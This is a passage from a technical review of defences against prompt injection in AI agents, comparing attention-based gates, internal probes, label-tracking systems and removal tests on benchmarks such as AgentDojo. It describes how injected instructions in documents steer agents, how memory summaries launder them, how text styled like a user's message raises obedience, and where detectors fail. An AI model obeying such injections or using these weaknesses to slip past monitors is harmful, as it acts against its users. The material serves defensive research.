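|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Argument check | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Isotope | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Isotope with boolean taint | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The methods in the last two rows use the same gate and differ only in how they pass influence from layer to layer, so the graded measure accounts for the rise from two harmless tasks to nine.

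Isotope's advantage over the argument check is much less clear, because the two differ by only one task on attacks and one on harmless tasks. The documentation still says that Isotope "strictly dominates" the argument check on both. The agent without a defence carried out only seven attacks, and a gate that missed one attack in three would still stop all seven about 6% of the time.

The developer chose the thresholds using seven of the 26 tasks, and the table includes those seven. On those seven, any tool-choice threshold between 0.10 and 0.50 stopped every attack without blocking a harmless task, so the threshold did not need fine tuning. But the developer also wrote all the tasks, and nobody has reviewed the results. The thresholds may not suit a larger model, and none of the attackers tried to keep their scores low.

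When an injection was present, the agent completed fewer of the users' requests with Isotope (8) than with the argument check (11) or with no defence. The documentation attributes this to the injection's real influence on the legitimate action. Suppose the note in the invoice tells the assistant to make a payment before replying to anyone. If the agent then emails Alice, its decision to do so at that moment came partly from the note, and the gate may withhold the email. The argument check looks only at Alice's address, which the user supplied, and lets the email through.

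Removing a tool after a blocked call can add to the loss. If the injected action and the user's task both involve sending an email, the agent loses the tool it needs for the user's own message. An attacker who can't get an unauthorised payment past Isotope might therefore still stop the agent from doing its work. By contrast, the agent with the argument check probably completed more requests than the undefended agent because the check stopped the injected action and left the agent free to return to the task.

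### Attacks with arguments from the user

In two of the injection tasks, the user's own request names the attacker's chosen recipient, so the argument check does not flag the call. One task involves a payment to a vendor, and the other involves an email to a colleague the user has told the agent not to contact. Isotope can still detect a high untrusted share in the choice of tool.

The argument check let through only one attack in the whole test, presumably one of these two. The model probably never attempted the other, since the check would have let that through too. Isotope's advantage on attacks of this kind therefore seems to be based on one example.

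The documentation calls the argument check "CaMeL-style", but it works differently from CaMeL, a 2025 defence. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL and FIDES both follow the Dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the context of the model that plans the actions. Isotope's baseline lets the model read everything and checks the arguments afterwards. In CaMeL, the planning model would not read the injected note, so the note could not cause it to pay the vendor. The two tasks expose a weakness in the developer's simplified baseline but don't show that Isotope is safer than CaMeL.

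The documentation also argues that a monitor outside the model cannot measure influence, so all it can do is refuse an action when untrusted text is present. Hiding the text is another option, and it requires no measurement.

### Planning without reading the document

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, hides text by storing it in variables. In the invoice example, FIDES would save the invoice that the search tool returns and show the planning model only a variable name. The planner could then use a second, isolated model with no tools to extract the total, which FIDES would store in another variable. The planner would then call the email tool with Alice's address and the name of the second variable, and FIDES would insert the total just before sending the message.

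The choice of tool and the recipient come from a context with only trusted text, while the body of the email carries an untrusted label. A policy can require the tool choice and recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted body. Isotope makes the same division between authority and content, but it uses a score instead of fixed labels. The injected note can still make the second model return a false total, but it can't make the planner choose transfer.

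Hiding text is not enough to guarantee safety, because the planner can ask to see a variable's contents. In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. Costa and colleagues had labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the result with checks on does not show whether developers would label their data correctly without knowing the attacks.

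The next table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed when no attack was under way.

| Environment | No defence | Labels and policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack | 93 | 20 | 48 |

Hiding the text restored much of the utility lost to the checks, except in travel. The policy for many travel tools permits untrusted text as long as no private data leaks, so an agent that read everything was rarely blocked. FIDES had to work with variables, which GPT-4o often confused. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

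A graded measure would be most useful where the planner has to read a document to do its job well. FIDES either hides the document or marks the whole context as untrusted, whereas Isotope lets the model read the document and permits actions that the document influenced only a little. Nobody has compared the two systems on the same tasks and model, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### When the user delegates the decision

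In one of Isotope's harmless tasks, the user asks the agent to act if a document contains an instruction to do so. The document should have a high share at the decision token, because the user has made the decision depend on it. The gate cannot distinguish this case from an attack. The documentation describes blocking the action as a real drawback, and this is probably the one harmless task that the agent failed to complete with Isotope. The user could declassify the document in advance, but would have to know which document and which tool the task involved.

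Requests like this are common in some applications. Costa and colleagues found that in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. FIDES blocked many banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended because the file could contain an attack.

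They also propose a way to allow some delegated decisions. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and add an event to the calendar if any of them requests a meeting. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, so the emails can influence the planner's choice by only one bit of information. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

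The sender of an email could still cause a false "yes" or invent the details of a meeting, but could not make the agent transfer money, because the planner never reads the instruction in the email. Unlike Isotope's score, which limits how much influence the document has, this method limits which decisions the document can influence. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo evaluation, so that evaluation does not measure its effect on completed tasks.

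### Access to the model

Only whoever runs the model can take Isotope's measurement, because the text of a tool call doesn't include the attention weights and internal vectors behind it. Isotope's web service therefore cannot score a finished call and must run the agent itself. A company that uses a closed model would need the provider to take the measurement, or would need to use a substitute model, as RTBAS does.

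Even a company with its own model may have to switch to slower attention software that stores the weights. The developer measured Isotope's overhead of 8.4% on one Apple laptop chip and compared the attention methods only on prompts of 256 and 512 tokens, much shorter than the histories that many agents build up. The timings are uncertain even on that chip. With all six versions of the rule running for comparison, one table in the documentation gives an overhead of 15%, while the main results table gives 27% to 41%.

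Isotope processes the prompt in pieces, but the memory needed for each piece also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the context. The developer suggests custom attention software that returns only the summary statistics the trace needs, but has not built it.

Systems that track labels outside the model, such as Microsoft's FIDES, avoid these requirements. FIDES is an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. It labels tool results and checks each tool call before it runs, so it doesn't need access to the model's internal values. Developers still have to label their data sources, and FIDES treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted by default.

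The experimental version also has the problem that graded measures try to solve. If a developer lets the main model read untrusted text directly, everything afterward counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text from the context. A harmless comment on a software bug and an attacker's edit to a file then carry the same integrity label.

### Following data into later sessions

An attention trace covers only text that the model processes together. Suppose the agent summarises the invoice, saves the summary as a note and reads the note in a new session a week later. Isotope could track the invoice's share of influence on each word of the summary while the model wrote it. But unless the program saved those shares with the note, the new session would receive only plain text. If the program then labelled the note as the agent's own trusted work, any influence from the attacker would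 count as trusted.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this danger. Many agents use a language model to condense their history before saving it. The condensed version can drop the suspicious wording and the name of the source but keep the part that triggers an action, so a later check for injected instructions may find nothing unusual.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which stores source labels alongside saved text. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, saves the graph at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. If the agent later emails a stranger, NeuroTaint can follow the links back through a saved note to the page it came from.

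A link in the graph shows only that influence was possible, so NeuroTaint looks for evidence that it occurred. It first checks whether the call contains text from the source, using hidden markers, matching character sequences and similarity of meaning. If it finds no match, it gives a language model two versions of the history, one with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call. This resembles a removal test, except that another model predicts what the agent would do.

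Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data influenced a sensitive action. The F1 score in the table combines the fraction of alarms that were correct with the fraction of real cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| System | Real cases found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
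| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The low score for FIDES is weak evidence of how well it prevents attacks. FIDES was built to block forbidden calls, not to work out afterwards which source caused them. Cai and colleagues treated it as raising an alarm whenever data could have travelled from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the authors connected it to those frameworks. They also designed the benchmark around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is meant to detect.

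The two systems performed almost equally on existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than influence. Both scored at least 0.99 on InjecAgent and exactly 0.760 on 79 cases from ToolEmu, another collection of simulated tool tasks. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces lists the FIDES and NeuroTaint papers as not peer-reviewed, while CaMeL's has passed peer review.

NeuroTaint's main result also depends on the agent's model. It found 94% of the real cases with GPT-4.1-mini but only 55% with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models refuse some attacks before making the sensitive call, which leaves no influence to find. The benchmark still counts those cases as misses, so the figures don't show how much of the drop comes from refusals and how much from NeuroTaint missing real influence.

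NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, so it can identify the source of a harmful payment but can't stop the payment. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that NeuroTaint's stored labels have no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who can write to the agent's memory could change a label from untrusted to trusted. An attention-based gate that relied on such a label would treat the attacker's text as trusted, even if it measured the text's influence accurately.

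## Whether the score rises when an injected instruction is obeyed

A gate like Isotope's works only if its score is high when the model obeys an injected instruction and low when it does not. Obeying an injection is easy to confuse with the injection being present or being recognised. An injection is present if someone other than the user has hidden an instruction in the input. The model recognises it if its written reasoning or internal state marks the text as an attack. The model obeys it if it does what the attacker wanted. In the invoice example, the injected note is present as soon as the search returns. The agent might then email Alice without noticing the note, email her and warn the user about it, or make the transfer, perhaps after writing that the note looks suspicious.

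A detector's AUROC depends on which of these events counts as an attack. Finding and removing malicious text requires a score that rises when an injection is present. A gate that withholds tool calls needs a score that rises when the agent obeys the injection, because withholding every call made while an injection is present would also stop the email to Alice.

Two October 2026 studies that tested Attention Tracker seem to disagree about how well attention does this. The method, by Hung and colleagues, measures how much attention stays on the trusted instruction.

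### Obeyed and ignored injections scored separately

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. Every prompt had a one-line system message, then a user message with the trusted task under one label and the outside text under another. A typical task was to summarise a support ticket or a log file. The models replied in text and had no tools to call.

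GPT-5.6-luna judged each reply twice. It first compared the reply with the injected instruction. The second time, it started by considering whether the user's task alone could explain the reply. A third pass settled the case if the first two disagreed, if either was uncertain, or if the quotations given as evidence did not match the reply. Of the 4,000 replies to the original attacks, 645 needed a third pass. Quoting, translating or warning about the instruction did not count as obeying it, but writing out commands for uploading credentials did, even though nothing ran the commands.

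By this standard, Qwen obeyed 800 of its 2,000 attacks and Gemma obeyed 569. The table shows the AUROC when each group is compared with the same harmless prompts. "Ignored" includes refusals.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
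| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. PIShield is a probe that separates clean prompts from injected ones at the last token of the prompt. Another classifier uses J-lens, a method from Anthropic that translates internal vectors into words, and was trained on how strongly words such as "injection" and "fraud" appeared. It also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it could not stop a reply from starting. The exposure probe and the role probe come from two studies described below.

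Attention Tracker was the best of the five at separating obeyed injections from harmless prompts, but one of the weaker ones on ignored injections. PIShield had the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and therefore refuse, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but affect the reply more. On Gemma, PIShield had the highest AUROC over all attacks (0.935, against 0.707 for Attention Tracker), so an operator who looked only at this figure would choose the detector that was worse at catching successful attacks.

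The version of Attention Tracker in this test follows Hung and colleagues' published code, which differs slightly from the description in their paper. For each selected head, it divides the attention to the trusted task by the total attention to the task and the outside text. Subtracting the average of these values from one gives the outside text's average share. Isotope's contested share has the same form but also counts indirect influence. On Qwen, the outside text's share averaged 0.81 for obeyed injections and 0.48 for ignored ones. On Gemma, the averages were 0.77 and 0.52.

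In this test, the score was higher when the model obeyed, but that does not establish that obedience raised it, because the obeyed and ignored injections were different texts. The authors acknowledge that the injections may also have differed in length, source and type of attack. They also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, which contained additional text. These made up 41% of the obeyed attacks on Gemma and 7% on Qwen. The gap between obeyed and ignored injections was about the same on both models, so the replacements probably explain little of it.

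### The same method on agent benchmarks

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested Attention Tracker on the five older and smaller models from Hung and colleagues' original study. They first repeated the original test on the deepset prompts and got an average AUROC of 0.97. They then used three sets of agent data: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, and LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on a simulated email assistant from a competition.

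When attention heads were selected on the usual synthetic sentences, the average AUROC was 0.57 on AgentDojo, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject. On AgentDojo, four of the five models scored between 0.39 and 0.59, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.83. An input counted as an attack if it contained an injection, whether or not the model would have obeyed it.

Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure on AgentDojo to its long, structured tool outputs, such as lists of transactions or messages. On Llama-3-8B, harmless and attacked inputs had largely overlapping focus scores on AgentDojo, but harmless inputs scored clearly higher on the short deepset prompts.

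An example with invented numbers shows how length alone could cause this. Suppose the user's request has 20 tokens that each receive 10 units of attention, while each token of a harmless tool output receives 1 unit. An injection adds 40 tokens that receive 5 units each.

| Tool output | Focus score, harmless | Focus score, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 200 / 400 = 0.50 | 200 / 600 = 0.33 |
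| 2,000 tokens | 200 / 2,200 = 0.091 | 200 / 2,400 = 0.083 |

The injection receives the same attention in both rows, but it barely affects the score of the long output. A harmless 2,000-token output also scores far lower than an attacked 200-token one, so no single threshold could work for both.

Length may not be the whole explanation, because the injection also affected heads differently. Kawasaki and Lee found that in Qwen2-1.5B, nearly every head gave the user's instruction a smaller share of attention when an injection was present on deepset and LLMail-Inject, but 42% of heads gave it a larger share on AgentDojo. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls, so it discards the evidence from that 42%.

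### AttnDA

To use the discarded heads, Kawasaki and Lee propose AttnDA, which gives every head its own weight. Leaving out a small correction for limited data, the weight is

weight of a head = (mean focus under attack − mean focus when harmless) / (variance under attack + variance when harmless)

and an input's score is the sum of each head's weight times its focus. Higher scores indicate an attack. Suppose that one head's focus falls from 0.60 to 0.40 under attack and another's rises from 0.30 to 0.36, and that each variance is 0.01. The weights are −10 and +3. A typical harmless input scores −10 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.30 = −5.1, and a typical attack scores −2.9. Attention Tracker would drop the second head and average whatever remained with equal weights.

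The table shows average AUROC over the five models. "Own data" means the authors selected heads or fitted weights on a training portion of the same dataset.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic data | AttnDA, synthetic data | Attention Tracker, own data | AttnDA, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
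| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA makes a large difference only on AgentDojo, and only when it learns its weights from AgentDojo itself. With weights learned from any of the other datasets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo. Attention at the last prompt token therefore contains usable information about injections in long tool outputs, but a developer would need labelled examples from the same kind of agent to extract it. AttnDA still transferred better than a classifier trained on the last layer's internal vectors. When tested on a dataset it had not seen, the classifier averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker.

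The AgentDojo figures rest on very few cases. Memory limits restricted the authors to two environments, banking (25 cases) and Slack (26 cases), and they divided these cases between training and testing. Even if all 51 cases were used for testing and split evenly between attacks and harmless inputs, an uninformative score could easily have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.66. Most of the single-model results fall inside that range. Gemma 2's AUROC of 0.83 is outside it, but fell to 0.53 when the authors selected the model's heads on AgentDojo's own data, which suggests that neither figure is precise. The authors' 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00, which accounts for the uncertainty from the small test set but not from the small training set.

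The other two sets have weaknesses too. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless inputs. The harmless emails for LLMail-Inject were made by having GPT-4o-mini remove the injected text from the attack emails, so they should nearly always be shorter than the originals. A focus score that only tracked length, falling as emails got longer, would partly separate the two groups.

Kawasaki and Lee also fixed a bug in the original Attention Tracker code. For most of the models, the code added the start-of-text marker twice, which shifted every later token by one position. It also counted one token too many in both the instruction and the data. As a result, it added up attention over slightly wrong stretches of text. The corrected version reproduced the strong deepset results, so the bug did not cause them, but it shows that a measurement by source can easily go wrong without any visible error.

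### How far the two studies disagree

The apparently conflicting figures, 0.949 and 0.57, measure different things. Kawasaki and Lee labelled inputs by whether an injection was present, so their results are comparable to Gupta and Tembey's figures for all attacks together, which are 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. The averages for InjecAgent (0.72) and LLMail-Inject (0.89) are in a similar range, and AgentDojo is the only outlier.

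Labels might also explain part of that gap. If the five older models ignored most of the AgentDojo injections, the fairer comparison would be with ignored injections, which gave 0.691 and 0.636, not far above 0.57 given the size of the AgentDojo sample. But this is a guess, because Kawasaki and Lee did not record whether the models obeyed.

Prompt form probably matters too. Gupta and Tembey put the task and the outside text under explicit labels in a single message, which makes the boundary clearer than in many agent histories. Results from their exposure probe suggest that such differences are important. The probe was trained on AgentDojo runs and scored 0.836 on their own prompts with Qwen and 0.683 with Gemma. Similar probes score above 0.93 on AgentDojo itself, although with other models.

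The two studies also used different generations of models, and neither tested the other's models on its own data. The alignment bug probably did not cause the disagreement, because Gupta and Tembey located the two stretches of text from fixed positions in their template and checked that the tokens matched.

Neither study makes the comparison that a gate depends on. Doing so would require running an agent with real tools, recording the score at the decision token, and comparing the scores for injections the agent obeyed with those for injections it ignored, using tool outputs of similar length. AgentDojo's checks could label whether the agent obeyed each injection, but a useful test would need far more than 51 cases.

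Two results come close to testing this. MindGuard's harder comparison, with calls that ignored a poisoned description, covers only tool descriptions, not documents. *BASIS* (2026), which Gupta and Tembey cite, trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether they would succeed. The first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but when the researchers used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was 0.707. The second probe averaged 0.953 on that prediction task. So information about whether the model will obey is available before it replies, but a score built to detect injections captures only some of it.

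### Injected text that resembles the user's

Another approach is to hold the injected command fixed and vary the text around it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* to test a theory about why models obey injections. They argue that a model infers who wrote a passage mainly from how the passage sounds, and much less from the markers around it.

To measure this, they placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and the model's reply. They then trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the markers. Userness is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role.

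They then put messages from real users inside the markers for tool output. In four models, the text still resembled a user's message internally. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the markers determined the role, Userness should have dropped to about zero.

In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and the authors measured Userness on the command alone. The agent obeyed in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. A second experiment measured how closely the injected text resembled the model's own reasoning in 626 attempts. The success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest resemblance to 90% in the group with the highest.

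These results are some of the clearest signs that a measurement taken before the model replies can predict obedience, and the agent trials involved a real action. But the surrounding text changed along with Userness, so it could also have persuaded the model in other ways. The role probe that Gupta and Tembey tested also scored obeyed injections higher than ignored ones, although it measured resemblance to a system message rather than a user message.

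Role confusion might also explain why attention moves to an injected instruction. If an attention head gives high weights to text that the model represents as a user's request, it would also give high weights to injected text that the model represents the same way. Nobody has tested this link between Userness and the focus score.

### Registering an injection and obeying it anyway

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on AgentDojo runs to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. Each probe reads the residual stream just before the model starts its reply. They tested eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on environments, attacks and system messages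 that were all absent from the training data.

Attention Tracker was near chance on AgentDojo, so these results suggest the focus score misses information that the model's internal vectors contain. The comparison is uneven, though, because Dong and colleagues had around 25,000 training examples for one of their models, while Kawasaki and Lee had a few dozen AgentDojo cases in total.

Registering an injection often did not prevent unsafe behaviour. Dong and colleagues examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns that contained an injection and that the probe had flagged. In 47.0%, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but its next action did nothing to avoid it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap.

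Whether the model obeyed an injected instruction was also harder to predict than whether one was present. On the same model, probes trained on exposure scored 0.959 to 0.976 on new data, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained on attack success. Some of this difference is probably unavoidable, because the outcome also depends on what the model writes after the probe takes its reading.

A presence score can still be useful if the response to it does little harm when the model would have ignored the injection anyway. When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. In eight difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Utility on harmless tasks was 69.1% with the warning and 65.6% without it. Inserting the warning at every turn worked about as well against attacks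 but reduced utility to 54.3%. Withholding the tool call at the same threshold instead would stop legitimate actions whenever an injection was nearby.

### Scores that respond to length or position

A high AUROC can also come from some incidental difference between attacked and harmless inputs. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, checked for this in probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that operates websites from screenshots and page text. Their probes reached 0.705 when the injection was in the page text and 0.771 when it was in a tool's output. A classifier reached 1.000 on both using only four numbers: the current step, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version.

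The perfect score was guaranteed, because the last number is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one. A deployed detector would not have that number, since it has no clean version of the prompt to compare with. If every attack in the test data adds text, a probe can likewise score well by responding to the added text and not to its meaning. When Li and colleagues compared injections with harmless additions of roughly the same length, the probes tended to score the harmless additions higher.

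The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 on injections in on-screen banners, and also on banners in which gibberish replaced the instruction. Its AUROC for telling these two kinds of banner apart was 0.489, no better than guessing. Against banners with harmless instructions it was 0.718, so the probe may have picked up some meaning, but there were only five such instructions. The test used one model and 20 test runs.

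Dong and colleagues reply that the problem shrinks with more data. As their training set grew, the gap between AUROC on training data and AUROC on new data narrowed, which they interpret as less reliance on shortcuts. This rules out shortcuts specific to the training settings, but not one that all the settings share, such as the extra text that an injection adds to a tool result.

Attention-based scores can have the same problem, as the arithmetic for long tool outputs shows. Isotope's contested share and MindGuard's ratio have not been tested with controls like these. A simple control would replace the injected note with a harmless note of equal length in the same place. If the untrusted share stayed just as high, the score would be responding to the extra text.

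### Attackers who know about the score

Few of these tests involve an attacker who knows which score is in use. AttnTrace's test against a single search method is an exception. Gupta and Tembey strengthened their attacks using only the models' replies, never the detectors' scores, and they ask for tests that use the scores too. Dong and colleagues rewrote injections until they succeeded against the model, and the existing probes still detected them with an AUROC above 0.99. But the rewriting did not target the probe, and they say their results do not establish protection against attackers who do.

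Wang and colleagues answer that such attackers would still have to draw the model's attention, but they describe this as a heuristic, not a proof. They add that attackers can rarely see the attention inside a provider's closed model. However, anyone can run open models, including the ones on which they tested MindGuard, and read their attention weights.

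## Checking attention against removal of the text

A removal test measures a passage's influence more directly than attention scores do, by deleting or neutralising the passage, running the model again and comparing the results. If the agent chooses the transfer tool only when the injected note is in its input, the note influenced the choice. Some defences use removal tests instead of attention, and researchers use the tests to check how accurate attention scores are.

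The usual measure is the change in the logarithm of the call's probability:

effect of a passage = log(probability of the call with the full input) − log(probability without the passage)

If the transfer has a probability of 0.90 with the note and 0.02 without it, the note's effect is log(0.90 / 0.02) = 3.8. The effect is zero for a passage that makes no difference and negative for one that makes the call less likely. The measure depends only on the ratio, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.045 also gives an effect of 3.8, even though the call remains unlikely.

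### Comparing the user's effect with each document's

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that runs removal tests only when the agent's input contains untrusted text and the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending, writing or executing something. The defence removes the user's request, then each tool result in turn, and calculates how each removal affects the proposed call. The table shows invented values for the invoice example.

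| Input | Transfer, log-probability | Effect of what was removed | Email to Alice, log-probability | Effect of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −2 | | −6 | |
| Without the user's request | −2.5 | 0.5 | −20 | 14 |
| Without the invoice | −14 | 12 | −12 | 6 |

The invoice affects the email too, because the model can't predict the total without it. But the user's request has a larger effect on the email, while the invoice has a larger effect on the transfer. CausalArmor flags a tool result if

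effect of the result > effect of the user's request − τ

where τ is a margin, zero by default. A larger margin flags more results. CausalArmor first divides both effects by the number of tokens in the output. At the default margin, this makes no difference, because both sides of the comparison have the same divisor.

The calculation covers the agent's written reasoning and the whole call, including the arguments. A harmless email that copies a long passage from a document could therefore depend more on the document than on the request. CausalArmor limits the harm from such errors by rewriting the flagged result instead of blocking the call. A second language model removes any instructions from the result. CausalArmor then replaces all the agent's reasoning after that result with a placeholder, and the agent writes its action again. The program executes the new action without another removal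 test.

Hiding the old reasoning matters because the agent may already have written that it needs to make the payment. When Kim and colleagues left out this step, the average attack success rate in their tests rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Many closed models do not report the probabilities that the test needs, so CausalArmor computes them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, and processes all the shortened inputs in one batch. Smaller substitutes missed more attacks, and only models with more than about 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all of them. Like the substitute in RTBAS, the one in CausalArmor may depend on different passages than the agent does.

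Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that an agent carries out any malicious action over T steps, when M such actions are available:

chance of a successful attack ≤ T × M × e^(−(β + γ))

Here β is the log-probability of the right action minus that of a malicious one when the rewritten text is absent, and γ is how much the rewritten text adds to that difference. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is 1.7%. The proof assumes that the rewriting works, and it does not show that the removal test will flag the right passage.

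### Removing the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that reverses the test. It keeps the documents, hides the user's request and checks whether the agent still makes the same call. If the agent does, the documents were probably enough to produce the call by themselves.

Each time the agent proposes an action, MELON starts a second run on the combined tool results so far. In this run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral task that asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. In the invoice example, the second run would read the note and call the transfer tool. MELON stops the agent if the original run proposes a similar call. If the original run proposes to email Alice instead, the agent continues, so an injection that the agent ignores does not necessarily interrupt its work.

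MELON stores the calls from earlier second runs, because a run without the user's task may reach the attacker's action sooner than the first run. It converts each call to a description, turns the description into a vector with an embedding model, and counts two calls as similar if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients but ignores the body. MELON doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works with closed models.

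On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. The share of tasks the agent completed without attacks fell from 80% to 68%, and API costs roughly doubled. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. All nine asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, and Zhu and colleagues consider these tasks real security risks.

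Among 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% were meant to produce a text reply, such as one persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the original run reused information it already had, while the second run called a tool to get it again.

### Rewriting the documents

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep both the user's request and the facts in the documents, but try to weaken any instructions. Their defence has a language model rewrite each tool result in up to three steps:

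1. Turn structured data, such as text that looks like a tool call, into ordinary sentences.
2. Change commands and direct address into third-person statements. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. Weaken claims that an action is necessary. If a document insists that the task can't be finished without paying A, the new version only reports that the document links such a payment to the task.

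The standard version uses the first two steps. AttriGuard then runs the agent's model on the user's request, the rewritten results and the agent's original actions so far. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small planning differences between the two runs from building up.

A proposed call survives if the new run makes the same call with the same arguments. If only the tool is the same, a second language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks calls that don't survive and tells the agent to continue with the task. In the invoice example, the rewritten invoice still contains the total, so the email should survive. The new run should not make the transfer, because the payment instruction is now only a statement that someone wanted a payment.

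The agent could always work from the rewritten text, but rewriting can lose details. When He et al. tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 54% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 67% when it used the original text and AttriGuard checked its tool calls. Neither setup let any attacks through, but using only the first rewriting step let 12% through.

### Results on the same agent and attack

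Kim et al. and He et al. both tested their defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows results for the benchmark's main attack, which presents the injected instruction as an important message from the user. The table also includes PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions from tool results without testing their influence.

| Tested by | Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attacks | Relative time |
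|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | 32.5% | 32.5% | 53.6% | 1.0 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.6% | 50.9% | 56.3% | 1.3 |
| | MELON | 0.5% | 13.8% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| | PromptArmor | 0.6% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 2.4 |
| He and colleagues | None | 33.0% | 31.3% | 57.6% | 1.0 |
| | AttriGuard | 0.0% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 2.8 |
| | MELON | 0.2% | 21.4% | 54.4% | 1.4 |
| | PromptArmor | 0.5% | 49.3% | 54.4% | 1.8 |

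All the defences stopped nearly every attack. MELON had the lowest utility under attack because it ends the whole run when it finds a match, while CausalArmor and AttriGuard let the agent continue. The two studies' times are not comparable because Kim and colleagues timed harmless tasks, while He and colleagues timed runs under a different attack.

Small differences in utility mean little here, because PromptArmor's utility without attacks differed by 13 percentage points between the studies. He and colleagues also excluded 62 of 944 attack cases and four of 96 user tasks, because the attacker only wanted a text reply or the user had fully delegated a decision to a document, which is a particular problem for removal tests.

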